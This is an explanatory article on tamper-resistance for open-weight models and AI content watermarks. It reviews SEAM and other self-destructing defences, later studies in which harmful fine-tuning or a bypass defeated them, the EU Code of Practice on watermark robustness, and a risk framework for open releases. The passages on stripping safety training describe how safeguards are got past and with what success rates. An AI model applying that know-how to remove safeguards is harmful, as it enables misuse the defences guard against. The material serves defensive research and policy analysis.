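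−η · |g_harm| · |g_ordinary| · cos φ

where η is the step size, the two *g* terms are the lengths of the gradients and φ is the angle between them. With a step size of 0.1, gradients of length 1 and a cosine of −0.8, the ordinary error rises by 0.08. SEAM also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and to do badly on harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage on the way.

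The SEAM defence had little effect on normal use. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model averaged 50.8% on four general tests with SEAM and 51.6% without it, and users could still fine-tune the protected model for harmless tasks about as well as before. After the strongest harmful fine-tuning, the protected model's general score fell below 30%, close to guessing on some of the tests, and its answers to harmful questions were uninformative. After weaker attacks, its general score stayed higher, but it remained mostly harmless.

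Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10% while the general score stays above 30%. No attack in their main comparison succeeded. In a separate test, they trained the defence on seven categories of harm and attacked with seven others. The mildest attack narrowly succeeded, with a harmfulness of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%. The undefended model reached a harmfulness of 27.1%.

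Self-destruction also deters an attacker less than its name suggests, because it ruins only one copy and the attacker still has the downloaded original. If a training run costs $20, forty failed runs cost $800, and the attacker needs only one success. Wang and colleagues unsuccessfully tried a few attacks designed to get around the defence. They left stronger attacks to later work and tested only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

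This approach has done poorly in later tests. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues bypassed SEAM without retraining the model, so they never triggered the trap. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0–2% to 73–96%, depending on the test.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested two other self-destructing designs and four defences that try to prevent harmful learning. The first design, CTRAP, simulates a harmful training step and teaches the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a meaningless error word. The second, SDD, teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text, in the hope that unlearning this habit will damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

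The attack was ordinary fine-tuning on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps. Defended models ended all 72 runs more harmful than they started, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the largest step size, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

The count of 72 out of 72 makes the results look worse than they are, because it includes rises in harmfulness as small as 0.02. VAA, one of the four other defences, kept harmfulness below 0.07 on one model throughout, although that model had much less general ability than the undefended version even before any attack. With CTRAP on the same model, harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52 while general ability fell only from 57% to 50%, which is probably too small a loss for an attacker to regard as self-destruction.

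The results fit the mathematics of SEAM, although Zloczower and colleagues did not test it. The formula above holds for small steps from the released weights, but the two gradients may not stay opposed once the weights have moved far away. The developer has to choose a defence before release, and the attacker then decides how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both harmfulness and ability at many points during an attack, which shows roughly how much ability the attacker loses at each level of harmfulness.

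### What the EU Code asks for

European rules now require watermarks to resist removal but don't specify how much removal should cost. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary guide to the EU AI Act's marking duties, and companies that sign it can show compliance more simply. Those duties have applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December.

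Signatories must mark most media with both digitally signed metadata, a label stored in the file, and an invisible watermark in the content itself. This covers sound, images, video, and text in files such as PDFs. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short texts need no watermark.

The marks must survive ordinary processing, including compression, cropping, paraphrasing, translation, and printing and scanning. Signatories must also decide which deliberate attacks, such as removal and regeneration, are plausible for their product, and assess those. These requirements apply only "to the extent technically feasible". The Code sets no minimum detection rate, and signatories may test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist.

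Using both metadata and a watermark doesn't necessarily double the attacker's cost, since copying a picture's pixels into a new file can leave the metadata behind. The watermark therefore has to provide nearly all of the resistance. If no better watermark is feasible, a company could arguably comply by using one that an attacker can remove for a fraction of a cent.

The Code also helps attackers by requiring a company to give the public access to its detector if the public may see its pictures. The European Commission encourages limits on the number of queries. Companies may restrict text detectors to verified experts for now. They may also offer detectors that look for traces of AI generation after a mark is gone, but the Code describes such methods as too immature to meet the legal standard.

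Signatories must forbid users to remove metadata marks intentionally, with exceptions such as security research, but for systems under free and open-source licences they need only tell users in the documentation to leave the marks alone. This lighter duty is realistic about what a developer can enforce after publication, but an instruction in the documentation doesn't make the marks any harder to remove.

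### A framework that starts from the stripped model

The Code covers marks on content and has no rules for refusals or missing knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) addresses both. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models, published it in November 2026.

Tse and colleagues divide possible attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. Publishing the weights exposes a model to all four. Ordinary users can then rely on the skills of the others, as in the second column of the worked example, so they conclude that an open model may count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

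The framework sorts releases into three zones. A green release may go ahead because the remaining risk is acceptable even if someone strips the safeguards or fine-tunes the model for harm. A yellow release needs restrictions, such as access for approved researchers only or a gradual rollout. A red release has to wait. As an example of a gradual rollout, Tse and colleagues describe Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which went first to selected security partners, then to a wider group through an online service, and became downloadable only after safety tests.

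The framework's approach suits published weights better than the Code's because it doesn't depend on the safeguard surviving. But it is no more precise, since it gives no figure for the cost of tampering and leaves the choice of zone to the developer's judgement. Z.AI also has a commercial interest in rules that allow open releases.

### Does weak protection help?

A protection that a determined attacker can remove may still stop everybody else. If 90 of 100 students who hand in machine-written essays never edit the text, a watermark that disappears under heavy editing can still catch most of them. Tse and colleagues argue similarly that the removable filters some developers publish with their models prevent accidental misuse, discourage unsophisticated users and give honest businesses something to build on.

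For models, this benefit shrinks once a copy without the safeguards is easy to find, because people who would never fine-tune a model themselves can download that copy. The safeguards then work mainly on people who use the standard version, for instance through a company's chatbot, and never look for another. That may be most people, but it probably doesn't include those who want help with a serious crime.

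The opposing worry is that weak protection leads people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Tse and colleagues note that common tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are. A developer who trusts such a test may publish a model it would have kept closed. The harm from that release could easily outweigh the casual misuse the safeguard prevents.

False confidence in the detector can also make removal more profitable. If teachers treat a missing watermark as proof that the student wrote the essay, a clean essay becomes more valuable (a higher V in the cost model), and so does the service that cleans it. Teachers who treat a missing watermark as no evidence either way keep most of the detector's benefit and give students less reason to pay for removal.

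A developer can likewise decide whether to release a model as if its safeguard had already been removed. If the model is acceptable without the safeguard, adding a weak one can only reduce misuse, provided it doesn't make the model worse for honest users. If the model is not acceptable without it, a safeguard that costs $2,000 to remove shouldn't change the decision, because only one person has to pay to remove it.
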